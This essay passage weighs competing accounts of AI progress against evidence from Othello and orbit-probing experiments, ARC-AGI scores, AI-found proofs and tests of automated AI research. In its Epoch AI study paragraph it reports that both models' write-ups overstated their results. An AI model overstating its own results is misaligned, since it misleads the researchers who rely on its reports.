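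The rule is harder to apply when an account makes no forecast. Someone who only extends a curve has no probability for the rewritten problems and has to get one elsewhere, perhaps from how often earlier models passed such tests. Explanations offered after the result also need care, since anyone can make an explanation fit a result they already know. An account should be judged by how likely it made the result beforehand. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complain that the strong scaling hypothesis fits every outcome, and an account that does so can't have made any of them very likely.

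The table shows what a forecaster would expect under each account. "Inputs" is the causal account based on chips, money, data and research effort.

| Observation | Extending a curve | Inputs | Prediction thesis | General learner thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next score falls on the trend line | Likely | Likely if inputs keep growing | Likely | Likely |
| Progress slows as soon as chips run short | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
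| Models trained only to predict text cope when the facts behind a text change | No forecast | No forecast | Likely | Possible |
| Ability rises a lot while the loss stays the same | No forecast | Likely if developers spend more on later training | Unlikely | Likely |
| Practice on checkable tasks also improves work that is hard to check | No forecast | No forecast | Possible | Likely |
| Gains stay close to the tasks that developers trained for | No forecast | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

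Ability has already risen greatly without a fall in loss, between GPT-4o and o3. This favours the general learner thesis over the prediction thesis, but it fits the inputs account about equally well, because OpenAI had also put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

### Othello boards and planetary orbits

The most direct way to test the prediction thesis is to train a network to predict something simple and then look for a model of the cause. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs they trap. They trained the network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and it learned to predict a legal next move almost every time.

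Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the position from the first network's internal numbers. It got about 98% of the squares right. A probe can find information that a network holds but doesn't use, so they also edited the internal numbers to flip a disc. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Defenders of the prediction thesis had a reason to expect this result that a loss curve alone could not give a forecaster.

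In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They checked whether a network could apply what it had learned about a system to new questions about it, as a scientist who understands the system can. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It was extremely accurate on solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999.

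They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Newton's law gives this force by a simple calculation from the masses and the distance. The network's answers were poor. When they used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five left out distance. The same program found Newton's law every time from the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

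Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, showed the networks a few examples, and checked whether two sequences of moves that lead to the same position got the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

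This result is compatible with Li's, because a network can hold information about the board, and even use it to choose moves, without relying on it for a new task. But the result counts against the idea that good prediction brings general understanding of whatever produced the data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network failed. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. It learned the layout of space only roughly, which made distances, and so forces, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

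Even then, what a network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse better (R² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The first network had learned something closer to Kepler's description of the shape of orbits, and the second something closer to Newton's explanation of it.

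The network that fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, predicted better than the one that calculated forces, because fitting a hundred points averages out noise that remains when a force is calculated from two. Reducing prediction error here favours a description of the orbit over a model of its cause, contrary to the prediction thesis's premise that further gains require a model of causes. An ellipse is still much more than a memorised list of orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based network would work in situations far outside its training, but they didn't test this.

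These networks were small and learned from a single kind of data. Language models are trained on text that includes Newton's work, and developers have trained them to use what they learn from text. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the cause, but we can infer little from them about what the strongest models have learned.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

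For the strongest models, we have to rely mostly on how they behave when they meet something new. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure this, in keeping with his view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting.

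The figures for people on the two older versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The figures for models come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded.

| Version | People | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 96.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 81.7% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
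| ARC-AGI-3 | People solved every game | 2.55% | 72.44% | 100% |

The two middle columns are the most informative. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have almost the same score on the grid puzzles but are 70 points apart on the games. Differences in how ARC Prize ran the models may explain part of the gap. Still, skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle evidently doesn't ensure skill at another.

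Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a post by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. A straight line through those points gives about 6% a year later. In December 2024 o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Its training included the benchmark's public training puzzles, which may explain part of the jump, since specialised systems trained on such puzzles had already passed 50% on hidden ones in a competition that year. Extrapolating from the GPT models greatly underestimated o3's score, and loss, which had barely changed, did not predict the jump either.

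One forecast made by extending a curve was right about the timing on ARC-AGI-3. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier. Another rise by the same factor would take the score past 100% by October, whereas another rise by the same number of points would take it to only 15%. Getting the timing right therefore depended on extrapolating by factor rather than by points.

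GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard set-up and 99.9% with different settings. On the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the other settings, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and a summary replaces older material when the conversation gets long. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that a similar change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. So some of what looked like an inability to learn occurred because the test discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Settings can't explain all of the improvement, because the best OpenAI score on the standard set-up still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

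ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the number of actions Astra took with the number taken by roughly 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected that models able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people, but the best models did not. ARC Prize had also relaxed its scoring since March, when the standard was the second-best person, but that change is far too small to account for the rise in scores from under 1%. The action counts leave out the enormous amount of practice Astra had in training, which would count under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

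Astra's notes are the nearest thing to a visible world model in a leading system. Astra recorded where objects were, which control moved which part, and what it planned to do next, in a shorthand it invented for each game. When researchers let it write code, it built a simulator of one maze, added rules for guards and patrols, and compared the simulator's predictions with what happened. A model that relied only on surface patterns would be much less likely to do this, so the notes are evidence for some kind of understanding, though they don't show that Astra gained it by predicting text.

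Developers may also have trained for the test. ARC-AGI-3 was public when Anthropic built Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on it in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

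A model that has become a better learner is likely to score high on both ARC-AGI-3 and Witness, while one that has only practised games similar to ARC-AGI-3's is likely to score high only on ARC-AGI-3. The Witness result therefore suggests that practice explains much of Opus 5's gain. A comparable result for Astra would be more useful evidence than another point on the public leaderboard.

It is similarly unclear how general Astra's own leap was. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index but scored 61 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

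Chollet deserves credit for saying beforehand what would change his mind. He had called language models a dead end for general intelligence. But when he released ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards general intelligence, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. In September he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his forecast for general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

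Others explained the result afterwards. Marcus (2026), who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of its surroundings, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that an OpenAI system builds them. Marcus was right that such models are useful, but Astra seems to have learned to build them in training, as believers in general learners would expect, and neither side had predicted when a system would do so.

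### Proofs and training methods

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by thezvi). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

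On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. If we spin a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

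Like the earlier new theorems, these results are strong evidence against the view that models only recombine what they have read, but they do much less to distinguish between the other accounts. Trends in scores on problems with known answers did not predict when models would solve problems without known answers. The results also give little support to the prediction thesis, because the models were trained with so much reinforcement learning as well.

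The general learner thesis did better, if we add that learning goes fastest where a computer can check the answers. Before the Riemann proof, Naam used that reasoning in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* to predict superhuman ability in formal mathematics, chess, Go and parts of programming. OpenAI had already reported an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations by then, so the forecast partly extended an existing trend. But Naam also expected no comparable leap in everything else, and that forecast could prove wrong.

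In October, Epoch AI had published a study with a very different result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

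This is a problem for a simple version of the checkability argument, because a researcher can also check a new training method by running it and looking at the score. But each check is slow and expensive. Suppose a model has a budget of $5,000 and a 1% chance of success on each attempt. At $10 per attempt, it gets 500 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one success. At $100 per attempt, it gets 50 attempts and a 39% chance. Training results are also noisy, so a good score doesn't prove that an attempt worked, whereas a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid.

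Models may also lack judgement about which ideas are worth trying. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which AI agents had six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, though they finished with more than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers knew the papers were AI-written and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' logs support their verdict. In a separate experiment by the company Prime Intellect, none of the agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method, though some models were much better researchers than others.

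No account predicted the 15% result. Someone who believes that skill in mathematics reflects a general ability to discover things should have expected a higher figure, so the study counts mildly against that belief. That evidence may soon be out of date, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came out in the summer, before the models that produced the November and December proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 two months before its successor nearly completed the benchmark. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but both had already been exposed to the human method. The study needs repeating with a method that the newest models haven't encountered.

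### Jagged ability

A model that could settle the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't invent a modest improvement in training would have what people call jagged intelligence. In The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that jaggedness reflects a basic limit of language models. When a person is good at one thing, we can usually guess what else they are good at, but with AI we can't. Mitchell concludes from the models' strange errors and failures to generalise that any world models they have "are not like ours".

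One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Several models did far worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one than on the original versions without them.

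This kind of failure counts against understanding. Any system that understands counting, whether a person or a neural network, should ignore the size of the fruit. A fair test would also give the altered problems to people, who are sometimes distracted too, and to current models, since those in the Apple study are now old. Opus 5 has trouble with unfamiliar combinations of rules, a more recent failure of roughly the same kind.

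Unevenness between subjects, by contrast, is evidence against human-like understanding, which few versions of the prediction thesis or the general learner thesis require. We find it odd when a model is brilliant at number theory and mediocre at planning experiments because people usually find number theory harder. But our own abilities would look just as odd to an outsider. Almost anyone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, although the multiplication takes far less computation. Evolution gave us practice at recognising faces, and developers have given models practice at proofs and code.

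*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) provides evidence against the strong claim that one general ability lies behind everything a model does and rises with scale. Correlated benchmark scores seem to support that claim, but the paper found that the dominant factor behind the scores of a large sample of models appeared to be a proxy for their size. Bigger models did better at most things. A statistical model of the scores that treated size separately from ability fitted the data better, and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws alone.

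Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, matters to a forecaster even if it isn't evidence about understanding, because most jobs combine many tasks. Mitchell recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to outdo radiologists within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven success within one line of work. The company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent working alone would complete it about 7% of the time.
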